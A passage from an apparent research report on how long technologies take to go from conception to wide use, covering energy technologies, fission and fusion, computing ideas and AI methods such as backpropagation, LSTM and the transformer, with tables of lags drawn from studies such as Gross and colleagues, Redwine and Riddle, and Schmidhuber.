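|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD television, world | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cash machine, UK | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 7 | 15 | 22 |
| LED bulb, UK | 1992 | 2002 | not by 2016 | 10 | over 14 | over 24 |
| Lithium-ion battery, world | 1979 | 1991 | 2006 | 12 | 15 | 27 |
| Video cassette recorder, UK | 1956 | 1975 | 1983 | 19 | 8 | 27 |
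| Mobile phone, US | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, UK | 1976 | 1981 | 2008 | 5 | 27 | 32 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 1957 | 1979 | 1997 | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Cathode-ray television, US | 1912 | 1938 | 1956 | 26 | 18 | 44 |
| Combined-cycle gas power, UK | 1949 | 1990 | 1995 | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 37 | 18 | 55 |
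| Car, US | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 23 | 46 | 69 |

The median time to reach the market is 18 years, and so is the median time to spread, but a technology can be quick at one and slow at the other. The compact fluorescent bulb took 5 years to reach the market and 27 to spread, while the video cassette recorder took 19 and 8. Those 19 years are counted from 1956, when the video tape recorder was realised after a six-year lag, according to the textbook list of conceptions and realisations. By then engineers had a machine for television studios, but they still had to make one for the home.

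Some of the longest entries depend on factors other than engineering. Large combined-cycle gas plants were on sale in Japan and France in 1970, but European rules restricted the burning of gas for electricity from 1975 to 1990. Once the rules changed, British companies built enough plants to pass the threshold in five years. Gross and colleagues count the restricted years as market time in their summary figures, so they name solar power, at 37 years, as the slowest to develop.

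The car's 69 years surprised them. They date the start of its market to the Ford Model T in 1908, although people had already been buying cars for about 20 years. Their end date is 1954, when Americans first had 20% of the 258 million household vehicles they would have in 2014. Much of the growth came from a larger and richer population, so the late date is a poor measure of how long the car took to become a practical product. Without the car, the range is 20 to 55 years.

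The 24 years for the LED bulb is a minimum, because LEDs made up only 0.6% of the bulbs in British homes in 2016. The overall median stays at 32 years as long as LEDs reached the threshold by 2024.

### Testing the explanations

The four ways of generating electricity had a median lag of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine consumer and end-use products. Among those nine, the median was 27 years for products that replaced an older one and 35.5 for wholly new products. A natural explanation is that replacements can use what is already in place for the older product. Cathode-ray televisions could not become widespread until there were broadcasts to receive, whereas LCD televisions used the existing broadcasts, sockets and living-room space, and went from prototype to widespread use in less than half the time.

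But only four of the products were wholly new, and two of those, the cash machine and the video cassette recorder, were as fast as a typical replacement. Power stations do not fit the explanation either. Gross and colleagues class a wind turbine as a replacement because it feeds the same grid as a coal plant, yet electricity was the slowest group.

Bento and Wilson (2016), in *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies*, tested the idea on 16 technologies, from steam engines to mobile phones. They measured the "formative phase", which runs from the start of regular commercial production until 2.5% of potential users have adopted the technology. It lasted 22 years on average. Technologies that could readily replace an existing one took 17 years, and those that needed new infrastructure or habits took 31.

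This result is fragile. Bento and Wilson sorted the technologies by their own judgement and accepted differences with up to a one-in-five chance of being luck. The slower group had only six technologies, including the stationary steam engine, which took 85 years. Without it, the group's average falls to about 20 years, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 14 years to about 3.

Another explanation is that power stations last for decades, so their owners are slow to replace them. *Understanding the UK Low Carbon Energy Innovation System* (Titley and Warwick, 2015) adds that plants are expensive, that their owners want to protect what they have already built, and that energy policy tends to change with elections. Bento and Wilson found no effect of equipment life on the length of the formative phase, which was 22 years both for technologies that last 20 years or more and for the others.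 Equipment life probably matters more later, when most potential buyers already own something that works. After US regulators required catalytic converters, every new car had one within a year, but it took ten years for 80% of the cars on the road to have one.

In the same sample, technologies whose unit size grew more than fivefold had shorter formative phases than those that barely grew (13 years against 24), although large machines should also take longer because each trial costs more. Bento and Wilson attribute this to the Second World War. Military customers who cared little about price and companies that shared their patents and designs helped catalytic cracking (a way of refining oil), jet aircraft and nuclear power complete their formative phases in 4, 7 and 13 years.

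None of this explains why simple objects can be slow. The zipper and the ballpoint pen needed neither a power grid nor a change in the law. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) dates the patent for the modern zipper to 1913 and the start of strong sales to the 1930s. The first patents for ballpoint pens date from the 1880s, but the first commercial pens appeared in 1939, according to Business Standard (2017).

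One reason is that the first version of a product is often not very good. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, argue that sales stay low until competitors enter the market and improve the product. Other researchers had attributed the growth in sales to falling prices. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, found that new competitors push prices down, but when prices fall very fast, fewer companies want to enter, which can delay the growth in sales.

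How quickly companies adopt new equipment depends a good deal on its up-front cost and the profit they expect from it. *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions* (Grubler, Wilson and Nemet, 2016) describes two older studies of industrial innovations. The time to go from 10% to 90% adoption ranged from 2 years for tin cans in American brewing to 52 years for electric humidity gauges in British weaving. After the researchers allowed for the industry, up-front cost and expected profit accounted for most of the differences.

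### Can a country switch in ten years?

*The history and politics of energy transitions* (Sovacool, 2016) collects ten cases in which a country or province changed its energy technology quickly. Nine technologies went from 1% to 25% of their market in 1 to 16 years, and Ontario stopped using coal for electricity in 11 years. Indonesia's government gave households a free gas stove and a full cylinder, and cut the kerosene subsidy. The number of gas stoves rose from 3 million to 43.3 million in three years.

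Grubler and colleagues replied that these times are not comparable with the slow ones in the historical literature. One objection is that historians usually wait for a 50% share, and that by stopping at 25% Sovacool halved his times. This overstates the problem. On the S-shaped logistic curve that Grubler and colleagues recommend, the time to go from a share *a* to a share *b* is proportional to

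ln(*b* / (1 − *b*)) − ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

which is 3.5 for 1% to 25% and 4.6 for 1% to 50%. If the technology eventually takes the whole market, the correction is therefore about 1.3, not 2, and Sovacool's slowest case goes from 16 years to 21.

Their other objections are stronger. Sovacool's fastest case, Brazil's adoption of cars that run on petrol or ethanol, took one year because he counted new sales. These cars made up about 90% of sales in 2009 but only 40% of registered cars in 2010, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

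Starting the count at a 1% share also leaves out the time it took to develop the technology, often in another country. For nuclear power in France, Sovacool counts 11 years and Gross and colleagues count 39. The two figures are consistent because Sovacool measures how fast France built reactors once it had committed to them, while Gross and colleagues start with a laboratory in 1941.

The size of the change matters too. Diesel and electric locomotives replaced steam in 12 years in the United States and 13 in the Soviet Union, on tracks that already existed. Building the American rail network took 54 years by the same measure, and the growth of all transport networks together took 80 years in both countries. Because the two economies were so different, the similar times suggest that politics has a limited effect on how long the largest changes take.

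Sovacool thinks both sides are partly right, and that the apparent speed of a transition often depends on what people count and when they start counting. His cases are good evidence that a finished product can spread in a few years when it is cheap, useful and easy to install, but they contain almost no information about how long it takes to develop one.

### Seven years from the university to the shop

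*Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1991) gives the shortest well-known average, 7 years from academic finding to first sale. Mansfield asked 76 large American companies about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The average covers the roughly 11% of products and 9% of processes that, without recent academic research, the companies could not have developed or would have taken at least a year longer to develop. The average ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 9.8 for metals.

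Mansfield's figure is low partly because he defined "recent" research as research done within 15 years of the first sale, so no lag could be longer than that. His average for drugs is 8.8 years, while Eder and colleagues found a median of 22 years from an enabling publication to a drug's approval. More than half of their drugs would fall outside his limit.

Mansfield also measured the lag from the *last academic finding* that the product needed. If a product drew on discoveries from 1950, 1965 and 1975 and went on sale in 1982, its lag is 7 years. This rule may affect the average more than his 15-year limit does, because an earlier study by Gellman had no such limit and still found an average of 7.2 years. Mansfield later repeated his survey for 1986 to 1994 and found that the lag had shortened significantly, according to AcaWiki's *Academic research and industrial innovation*.

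Agarwal and Bayus counted from the invention and got a much longer figure. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, their 30 consumer and industrial products all succeeded and created new markets. Bento and Wilson report that these products took an average of 30 years to go from invention to first sale, and another 14 for sales to take off. *Incubation of an industry* puts the first stage at 26 to 28 years, citing Agarwal and Bayus and one other study.

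The second stage varied widely in length among the products that Bayus and colleagues list. Sales of compact disc players took off after 2 years and sales of electric blankets after 37, and the median was 10. Products first sold before 1940 took 18 years on average and later ones 10, but some of that difference may arise because the list could not include recent products whose sales had not yet taken off. Bento and Wilson found no clear trend in their energy technologies.

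These averages differ mainly because they cover different stretches of a technology's history.

| From | To | Cases | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last academic finding needed | First sale | Products and processes based on recent research | 7 (mean) |
| Invention | First sale | 30 new kinds of product | 26 to 30 (mean) |
| First sale | Sales take-off | The same 30 | 14 (mean), 10 (median) |
| Regular production | 2.5% of potential users | 16 energy technologies | 22 (mean) |
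| Laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | 13 technologies | 32 (median) |
| 1% of a national market | 25% of it | Nine fast transitions | 1 to 16 (range) |

Estimates for the American car alone span almost the whole range, depending on what is measured. Karl Benz was selling cars regularly by 1888, three years after the first prototype. Bayus and colleagues count 18 years of low sales, from 1890 to 1908. Bento and Wilson measure a formative phase of 23 years, ending in 1911, and the full count by Gross and colleagues is 69 years. The three-year figure is the relevant one for forecasting when a technology will first work, though Benz built on decades of other people's work on the engine.

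### The fission bomb and fusion power

Two nuclear programmes show how far money can shorten the time before a technology works. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, less than seven years later. Fusion power would make electricity by joining light nuclei. Physicists have pursued it since the early 1950s, but as of December 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

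Comparing the fission bomb with fusion power exaggerates the contrast between fission and fusion, because a bomb has to work only once, at any price, while a power station has to run for years and sell its output. The first fusion bomb also came early, in 1952. Fission power first reached a grid in 1954, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, about 15 years after Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission. Even so, fusion power has already taken about five times as long.

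Fission had the easier physics. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus at room temperature, and within months of discovering this, physicists found that each split releases more than one new neutron, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The estimate was far too low, but it persuaded the British government that a bomb was practical.

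Much of the remaining work was industrial. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, and the chemical methods available at the time could not separate it. The Manhattan Project spent about $2 billion, mostly on factories and materials. It tried several separation methods at once and built reactors to make plutonium, a different bomb fuel. In 1944 its scientists found that their simplest bomb design would not work with that plutonium. They switched to a harder design, which they tested successfully a year later, and kept the uranium bomb as a backup.

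Money paid for those parallel attempts, but it did not produce the discovery that started them. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but failed to find an element that could sustain one. Hahn and Strassmann were not looking for a chain reaction when they found fission. The bomb took 12 years from Szilard's idea, and for the first five nobody knew which material to use.

Fusion requires much more extreme conditions. Nuclei repel each other, so the fuel must be extremely hot, and it must also be dense enough and keep its heat long enough for the reactions to sustain themselves. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, the condition is roughly

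*n* × *T* × *τ* > 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where *n* is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, *T* is the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (one is about 12 million degrees Celsius) and *τ* is the time in seconds that the fuel holds its heat. At 150 million degrees and 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, *τ* has to be more than two seconds. The hot gas is turbulent and loses heat in ways that early theory did not predict, so researchers had to build machines to find out how large the losses were.

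Fusion never had a crash program like the Manhattan Project. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration set out several funding options, projecting a demonstration power plant in about 1990 under the most generous and possibly never under the cheapest. Actual budgets later fell below the cheapest option. More money would probably have helped, but the 1990 date deserves little trust. Princeton's TFTR, a large reactor that the United States did fund, was meant to produce as much fusion power as the heating power it took in, but its best result, in 1994, was a little over a quarter of that.

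In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California ran the first laboratory experiment to release more fusion energy than it delivered to the fuel target. The lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, which released 3.15 megajoules. But the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the experiment was still far from a power station.

Private companies are now trying to build smaller reactors. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, for example, designed one around very strong magnets. The magnets are made from a type of superconductor that two physicists outside fusion research discovered in 1986. A larger fusion budget in the 1970s could have paid for more reactors, but not for these magnets, because the material hadn't been discovered yet.

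The largest fusion project is ITER, an international reactor under construction in France. Its partners signed their agreement in 2006, and under the schedule they announced in 2024 it will start running on deuterium-tritium fuel in 2039. ITER is an experiment and will not generate electricity. With more money, governments could have built several other designs alongside it, but they would still have had to wait for the results to know which one to turn into a power station.

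## How long do ideas in computing take to reach wide use?

Computing is the obvious comparison for a new AI method, because software needs no factory and usually no regulatory approval, and its makers can copy a working program to millions of machines at almost no cost. The few studies that have measured how long ideas in computing take to reach users mostly give averages of between 10 and 20 years, which is not much shorter than in energy and medicine. If factories and regulators caused most of the delay in those two fields, the difference should be much larger.

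### Seventeen years to maturity

In the best-known study, published in 1985, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle examined why new software methods took so long to come into general use, a question that worried the US Defense Department at the time. They compared 14 case studies written by specialists, covering subjects such as compilers, structured programming, the Unix operating system, the Smalltalk-80 programming language, formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) and a US Air Force regulation.

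Redwine and Riddle divided each history into six phases, which Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes as follows.

| Phase | What happens | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Researchers explore ideas | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate and parts of the problem are solved | A clear solution, in a paper or a demonstration |
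| 3. Development and extension | First trials | A version that people can use |
| 4. Internal exploration | The developers apply it to real problems | Use by people outside the group |
| 5. External exploration | Outsiders do the same | Substantial evidence that it is worth using |
| 6. Popularisation | Commercial versions spread | Milestones at 40% and 70% of the community |

Pfleeger's *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (1999) reports that technologies took an average of 17 years to go from concept formulation to the point where popularisation could begin, with a best case of 11 years and a worst of 23. Locklear gives the same numbers but starts the 23-year case one phase earlier, at basic research. Both counts end before most programmers have adopted the technology.

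Redwine and Riddle also found that a developed technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. In Locklear's account, this period also ends at popularisation, so the 7.5 years are the last part of the 17. If both averages cover the same technologies, it took about 9.5 years to get from a concept to something people could use.

The computing industry can replace its products quickly even if ideas take seventeen years to reach wide use, because a new product can be built almost entirely from old ideas. Pfleeger notes that in 1997, half of Hewlett-Packard's revenue came from products less than two years old.

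The average has several weaknesses. By 1985 only six of the 14 technologies had reached popularisation, among them compilers, Unix and structured programming. Knowledge-based systems, AI programs that reason from rules supplied by experts, were still in phase four. The full lag for the eight unfinished technologies was unknown, so an average over the other six would be too short. Pfleeger objects that the word "technology" covered everything from a broad principle to a single product, which makes the cases hard to compare. She also notes that some tools are useful only to a minority of programmers and could never reach 70% of them.

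Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases to establish a typical lag. They considered it difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others.

Riddle had given a similar answer a year earlier in the title of a pilot study, *The Magic Number Eighteen Plus or Minus Three*. The two studies share an author, so they are not independent evidence. Later researchers have mostly applied the six phases to one field at a time, which adds single cases but no new average. Software architecture for robots, for example, took about 20 years to mature.

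### The chart of billion-dollar industries

The other much-quoted figure for computing, 10 to 15 years, comes from a chart known as the "tire tracks" diagram. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, first published it in 1995, and the latest version is in their *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). Each area of research has its own set of lines along a time axis, with red for university research, blue for company research and green for products. Arrows between the lines show where ideas, people or technology moved from one to another.

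In his course on technology policy, the computer scientist Ed Lazowska drew the usual lesson from the chart, that it typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from an idea to an industry with $1 billion in annual revenue (Lazowska, 2004, *The IT Innovation Ecosystem*).

The line for microprocessors shows how much the lag depends on where the chart's designers start a line. The 2012 version took its dates from research on one style of processor. The National Academies' *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2016) reprinted the chart with a correction. Research now starts in 1965, the first product (Intel's 4004) appears in 1971, and the industry reaches $1 billion in 1981. That makes the lag 16 years from the start of research and 10 from the first product. But according to the note on the correction, research on computer architecture goes back to the 1940s, which would make the lag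 more than 30 years.

The chart cannot show how often research succeeds. According to the National Research Council's *Continuing Innovation in Information Technology* (2012), the committee that updated it that year was instructed to depict the role of research in creating billion-dollar industries. The chart therefore leaves out ideas that never produced one. The members relied on their own knowledge and on suggestions from other researchers. Advocates of research funding had used earlier versions in presentations to Congress, to counter the belief that the computer industry could manage without publicly funded research. A set of well-documented successes is reasonable evidence against that belief. The NSF, which sponsored TRACES, also paid for the 2012 and 2020 updates.

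Even the ideas that succeeded vary a great deal in how long they took to reach wide use. The dates below come from the National Academies, except those for multi-touch screens, which respond to several fingers at once.

| Idea | Starting point | Product | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Wide Web | Tim Berners-Lee's system, 1990 | Netscape's browser, 1994 | 4 |
| Ethernet (local networks) | Invention at Xerox, 1974 | 3Com's first product, 1981 | 7 |
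| Simplified "RISC" processors | IBM research project, 1975 | MIPS R2000 chip, 1985 | 10 |
| Timesharing (many users on one computer) | First suggestion, 1954 | General Electric's service, 1965 | 11 |
| Multi-touch screens | Research paper, 1985 | First major products, 2007 | 22 |
| Packet switching (the basis of the Internet) | Research at RAND, 1961 | Commercial Internet backbone, 1990 | 29 |

The web reached wide use quickly partly because Berners-Lee could build on an international network that was already working by 1990, after the slow development of packet switching. Makers of LCD televisions could similarly rely on existing broadcasts.

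The same dates provide a check on one of Redwine and Riddle's cases. They say structured programming became popular in 1976. That is 16 years after Algol 60, a programming language that embodied some of its principles, but only 8 years after Edsger Dijkstra's 1968 attack on the "go to" statement.

### Ideas that waited for something else

Some ideas in computing made little progress for decades and then revived. The 2020 edition describes several, including neural networks, and their revivals had different causes.

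A virtual machine is a program that behaves like a separate computer, so one physical machine can do the work of several. IBM developed the idea in the 1960s to share expensive mainframes and had a commercial version by 1972. IBM kept selling the software for decades, but according to the National Academies, research on virtual machines had almost stopped by the 1980s. In 1997 Mendel Rosenblum's group at Stanford revived the idea for a different reason. Adding processors to a computer stopped making it faster beyond about a dozen, because they all shared one operating system. Virtual machines let the computer run several operating systems at once. Cloud computing, which Amazon began selling on a large scale in 2006, depends on the same technique. The lag for virtual machines is therefore less than 12 years if measured to IBM's product and about 40 if measured to cloud computing.

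Virtual reality depended on hardware that took decades to develop. Ivan Sutherland demonstrated a headset with computer-generated images in 1968, but it was heavy, the computers were expensive, and the images were simple line drawings. Good headsets needed small, bright displays and cheap motion sensors, and much of that technology came from work on smartphones, missiles and robots. Headsets that cost $40,000 in 2013 cost less than a smartphone by 2020. As with fusion, a larger budget in the 1970s would have helped only a little.

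Formal verification was a sound method for decades before it became practical. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out how to reason about programs with logic in the late 1960s, but people had to construct the proofs by hand. The method was still largely confined to research in 1990. It became practical as researchers built solvers, which are programs that search automatically for solutions to large sets of logical equations. Chip designers now use formal techniques routinely, and Amazon uses them to check that one cloud customer cannot read another's data.

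Whether this counts as a revival is debatable. The newsletter Computer Things argues that formal methods never had a breakthrough that made everyone want them, and that use grew gradually as better tools lowered the cost. Z3, a solver that was much easier to use than earlier ones, contributed indirectly by helping people build better programming languages. Chiari (2025) describes limited progress in the wider software industry, where people see the methods as requiring rare expertise. Formal methods have reached wide use in chip design, but they had still not done so in ordinary software after more than 50 years.

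These cases are weak evidence of how often stalled fields recover. The National Academies call the pattern "resurgence" and define it as uneven research that eventually succeeds, which excludes fields that stalled permanently.

### How old is the research that patents cite?

Patent citations let researchers measure lags on a much larger scale. In *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked at 23,432 papers from four leading conferences on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and found about 70,000 citations to them in US patents. On average, the paper was 10.5 years old when the patent cited it. The standard deviation was 6.8 years, so lags within one standard deviation of the average range from about 4 to 17 years.

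A patent's citation of a paper shows that someone saw a connection between the research and the invention. Applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their claim, and patent examiners add more, so a citation doesn't prove that the inventor learned anything from the paper. When other researchers interviewed 36 inventors, they found that 44% of the citations to science were important or very important to the invention, and another 34% were background.

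A patent also may not lead to a product. Cao and colleagues cite an estimate that 97% of patents never earn back the cost of filing them. Plenty of software also reaches users without a patent, so the method misses some successful ideas and counts many unsuccessful ones.

The average can also mislead because it counts every citation, including those made long after an idea has reached the market. The 1985 paper on multi-touch input has 708 patent citations, more than any other in the sample. One is in an Apple patent issued in 2012, five years after the iPhone went on sale. The lag to that patent's issue date is 27 years, although the idea took 22 years to become a product. Measuring the time to a paper's *first* patent citation avoids this problem. For papers published before 2000 that were cited by a patent, that time averaged 10.4 years, almost the same as the overall figure.

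The lag has also grown, although Mansfield and others found lags getting shorter. The median age of the cited papers rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Part of this rise was inevitable because the papers in the sample start in 1980, so a 1989 patent could cite papers up to nine years old, while a 2014 patent could cite papers up to 34 years old. But the papers that patents cite from science in general also got older, from about 8 years in the 1990s to about 15 in 2018, and science was not a young field in the 1990s.

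Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement for other areas of computing and found average lags of 10 years for computer vision, 13 for language processing and 17 for AI. The AI figure comes from two general conferences, one of which dates from 1969, so patents had more old papers to cite. The longer average therefore does not show that AI ideas take seven years longer than vision ideas to become useful.

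The study also gives a rough forward count, from papers to later patents, which the National Academies' chart lacks. Patents had cited between 30% and 50% of the papers published before about 2005. The rest had no patent citation after at least 13 years, even though it is much easier for a paper to be cited in a patent than to lead to a successful product.

### Where the years go

Without having to wait for factories or regulators, computing ideas are still delayed, in large part, by the work of turning them into something other people can use. In Redwine and Riddle's cases, reaching that point took more than half of the 17 years, if the two averages are comparable. Large fields were slow because several of their parts had to mature first, and systems that combined many techniques took extra time to integrate. Single concepts such as structured programming matured faster, but most programmers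 could not use them until someone turned them into specific techniques and tools.

Some of the delay comes from hardware rather than the idea itself. Software depends, as virtual reality did, on what manufacturers can make and at what price.

The rest of the delay comes from users. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, judged that programmers were ignoring the lessons of recent years about half the time, partly because they had gaps in their education and resisted disciplined methods. Redwine and Riddle found that new methods failed to spread without training, committed managers and evidence that the methods had worked for someone else. Where people already felt an urgent need, they adopted new methods almost immediately.

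The patent data offer some support for the idea that knowledge travels slowly. By 2018, inventors who cited their own papers were citing work less than 6.3 years old on average, while other inventors were citing work more than 14.6 years old on average. The gap probably exaggerates how much time inventors save by already knowing the research, because nobody can cite a paper of their own from before their career began.

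Quick adoption also has drawbacks. Pfleeger describes companies that bought programming tools before anyone had tested them properly, and the tools then disappeared from the market. In a study of adoption, these purchases would look like very short lags, even though the technology had not succeeded.

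## How long did AI's own ideas take?

Earlier AI ideas are the closest precedents for a new AI method. Six ideas behind modern systems took from 2 to about 25 years to get from conception to first practical use. The median is about 12 years, close to the averages for computing as a whole.

Backpropagation calculates how much each connection in a neural network contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust every layer. A convolutional network searches every part of an image for the same small patterns. Long short-term memory (LSTM) lets a network carry information across a long sequence, such as a sentence. Temporal-difference learning improves a prediction by comparing it with the next one, so a game-playing program can learn before the game ends. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images until they can produce a new image from noise alone. A transformer learns which words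 in a passage are relevant to which others, and can process them all at once.

| Idea | Conception | First demonstration | First practical use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks trained by backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | Mid-1990s, reading documents | 1998 or 2010 |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 1979 | Mid-1990s, reading cheques | After 2012 |
| LSTM | 1995 | 1997 | 2015, Google Voice | 2016–17 |
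| Temporal-difference learning | 1988 | 1992 | Mid-1990s, backgammon programs | No clear date |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2015 | 2022, image generators | 2022–23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 2017 | 2019, Google Search | 2022–23 |

*Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) gives the conception dates for the first three. Schmidhuber helped invent LSTM and concedes that writing this history himself seems to imply a conflict of interest. The other three dates are those of the papers that introduced the methods.

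The date when backpropagation came into wide use depends on whether one counts any use of it or only its use in networks with many layers. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, a 1998 paper by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, described it as probably the most widely used learning algorithm of any kind. Schmidhuber counts to 2010, when researchers began to accept it for networks with many layers. Measured from 1970, the lag is 28 years by the first date and 40 by the second.

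LSTM has the best-documented delay between research and working technology. In 1991 Sepp Hochreiter, then Jürgen Schmidhuber's student, showed why recurrent networks could not learn from events many steps back. Training sends an error signal backwards through the sequence, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps, and if it is 1.1, the signal has grown almost 14,000-fold. LSTM keeps the signal roughly constant. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) showed that LSTM could solve artificial problems that no earlier recurrent network had solved.

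Getting from artificial problems to a product took another 18 years. Schmidhuber's group improved the design, first applied it to speech in 2004 and won handwriting competitions with it in 2009. In July 2015 Google used it to transcribe voicemail and cut errors by 49%, according to *Neon prescription... or rather, New transcription for Google Voice* (Danko, 2015). The design replaced a method that had been the state of the art for more than 30 years (Beaufays, 2015, *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*).

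Google Translate adopted LSTM in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports about 60% fewer errors than the old system on several popular language pairs. Google's engineers had to split rare words into pieces, spread the training over many processors and, to answer users quickly, store the network's numbers less precisely. According to Schmidhuber, LSTM by that year accounted for more than a quarter of the computing power Google's data centres used to run neural networks. The transformer appeared in 2017 and soon displaced LSTM in translation, so LSTM took about 20 years to become dominant and remained so for only a few.

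The delay for temporal-difference learning is harder to measure. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program learned to play well by this method in 1992, and commercial backgammon programs soon adopted it. Few other products used it for the next 20 years. It may have reached the most people through ChatGPT, because the algorithm OpenAI used to train the chatbot from human ratings uses temporal differences to assign credit to different parts of an answer.

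The newest ideas in the table spread fastest, but a lag that began in 2015 can be complete by December 2026 only if it lasted 11 years or less. Other ideas from the same period as the diffusion and transformer papers may be spreading more slowly and not yet be widely known. There is also reason to expect real acceleration, because researchers already had fast chips, large datasets and software for training networks when both ideas arrived.

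### Four start dates for ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and one could reasonably measure its lag from any of several earlier ideas. The third column below applies Schmidhuber's rule of thumb that computing becomes ten times cheaper every five years.

| Start | Years to ChatGPT | Fall in the cost of computing | Already in place at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 1958 | 64 | 6 trillion-fold | Digital computers and simple models of neurons |
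| Backpropagation, 1970 | 52 | 25 billion-fold | Networks that could learn in one layer |
| AlexNet, 2012 | 10 | 100-fold | Deep networks, suitable chips and large datasets |
| Transformer, 2017 | 5 | 10-fold | The same, plus mature software and willing investors |

Counting from 1958 means treating all research on neural networks as the development of one product. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron sorted simple patterns by adjusting a single layer of connections. According to CNA (2020), a US defence research organisation, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, write and be conscious. Nobody yet had a good method for training more than one layer, so the 64 years include the time spent finding such a method as well as the time needed to develop it.

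If we count from 1970, the training method already existed, although nobody had yet applied it to a neural network. The main things missing were digital text, which was very scarce, and computing power, which was billions of times too expensive.

AlexNet, a convolutional network, won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and convinced many researchers that deep networks worked. If we count from 2012, we include the five years researchers took to adapt such networks to language and develop the transformer.

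After the transformer, the work was mostly scaling and training. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, had 117 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns. GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. By Schmidhuber's rule, computing became only about 2.5 times cheaper in those two years, so most of that growth came from OpenAI spending more. OpenAI also needed a way to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had published a method for training AI on human preferences in 2017, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 before releasing ChatGPT.

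Some forecasters instead start the count in 2018, when LLMs were still obscure. Schmidhuber would start it in 1991, when he published a network that he regards as an early form of the transformer. That would make the lag 31 years.

Five years is a fair comparison for a new design that companies can train with their existing chips, data and software, but not for a principle that works only on paper and needs equipment nobody can build. The ten years from AlexNet may be a closer comparison for a proposal between these two, since by 2012 researchers had a convincing result in one area but not yet a design that worked well for language.

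### What ended the wait

For backpropagation, much of the first delay came from what researchers believed about neurons. The method calculates how a small change in one connection would change the network's final error. Suppose a connection *w* feeds a neuron with output *h*, which feeds another with output *y*, and the error is *E*. Then

d*E*/d*w* = d*E*/d*y* × d*y*/d*h* × d*h*/d*w*

Most researchers in the 1960s modelled neurons as switches that were either on or off, as they thought real neurons were. Backpropagation needs neurons that respond smoothly. A small change in a switch's input doesn't change its output except at the exact point where it flips, so the switch's factor in the formula is almost always zero, which makes the whole product zero.

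Paul Werbos saw this around 1971, as a graduate student at Harvard. He later recalled that his committee first doubted the method would work and then considered it too simple for a thesis. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, declined to support him because he thought nobody would believe two non-biologists who contradicted the standard account of neurons. Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis used the method to fit a model of political change, but almost nobody noticed it.

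David Rumelhart rediscovered backpropagation in 1982. His colleague Geoffrey Hinton objected that a network would get stuck in a "local minimum", a solution that no small change can improve even though much better ones exist. Hinton spent more than a year on another method before giving backpropagation a proper trial. In 1986 he, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation famous.

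The main change was better evidence that the method worked. LeCun and colleagues credit the discovery that local minima rarely cause trouble in practice, the popularisation of the method by Rumelhart and others, and its success on complicated tasks. James McClelland, who worked with Rumelhart, told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that others had found the method at around the same time but that these demonstrations won people over. Computing had also become about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985. Even so, the early networks were very small, and a more receptive committee might have saved several years.

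A second wait followed, and until 2010 many researchers thought that a network with many layers needed preliminary training on unlabelled data. That year Schmidhuber's group trained one with ordinary backpropagation and set a record on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used since the 1990s. The group's main advantage was a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that does many calculations in parallel. Because the algorithm and the data were both old, this is unusually clear evidence that a lack of computing power had been holding the method back.

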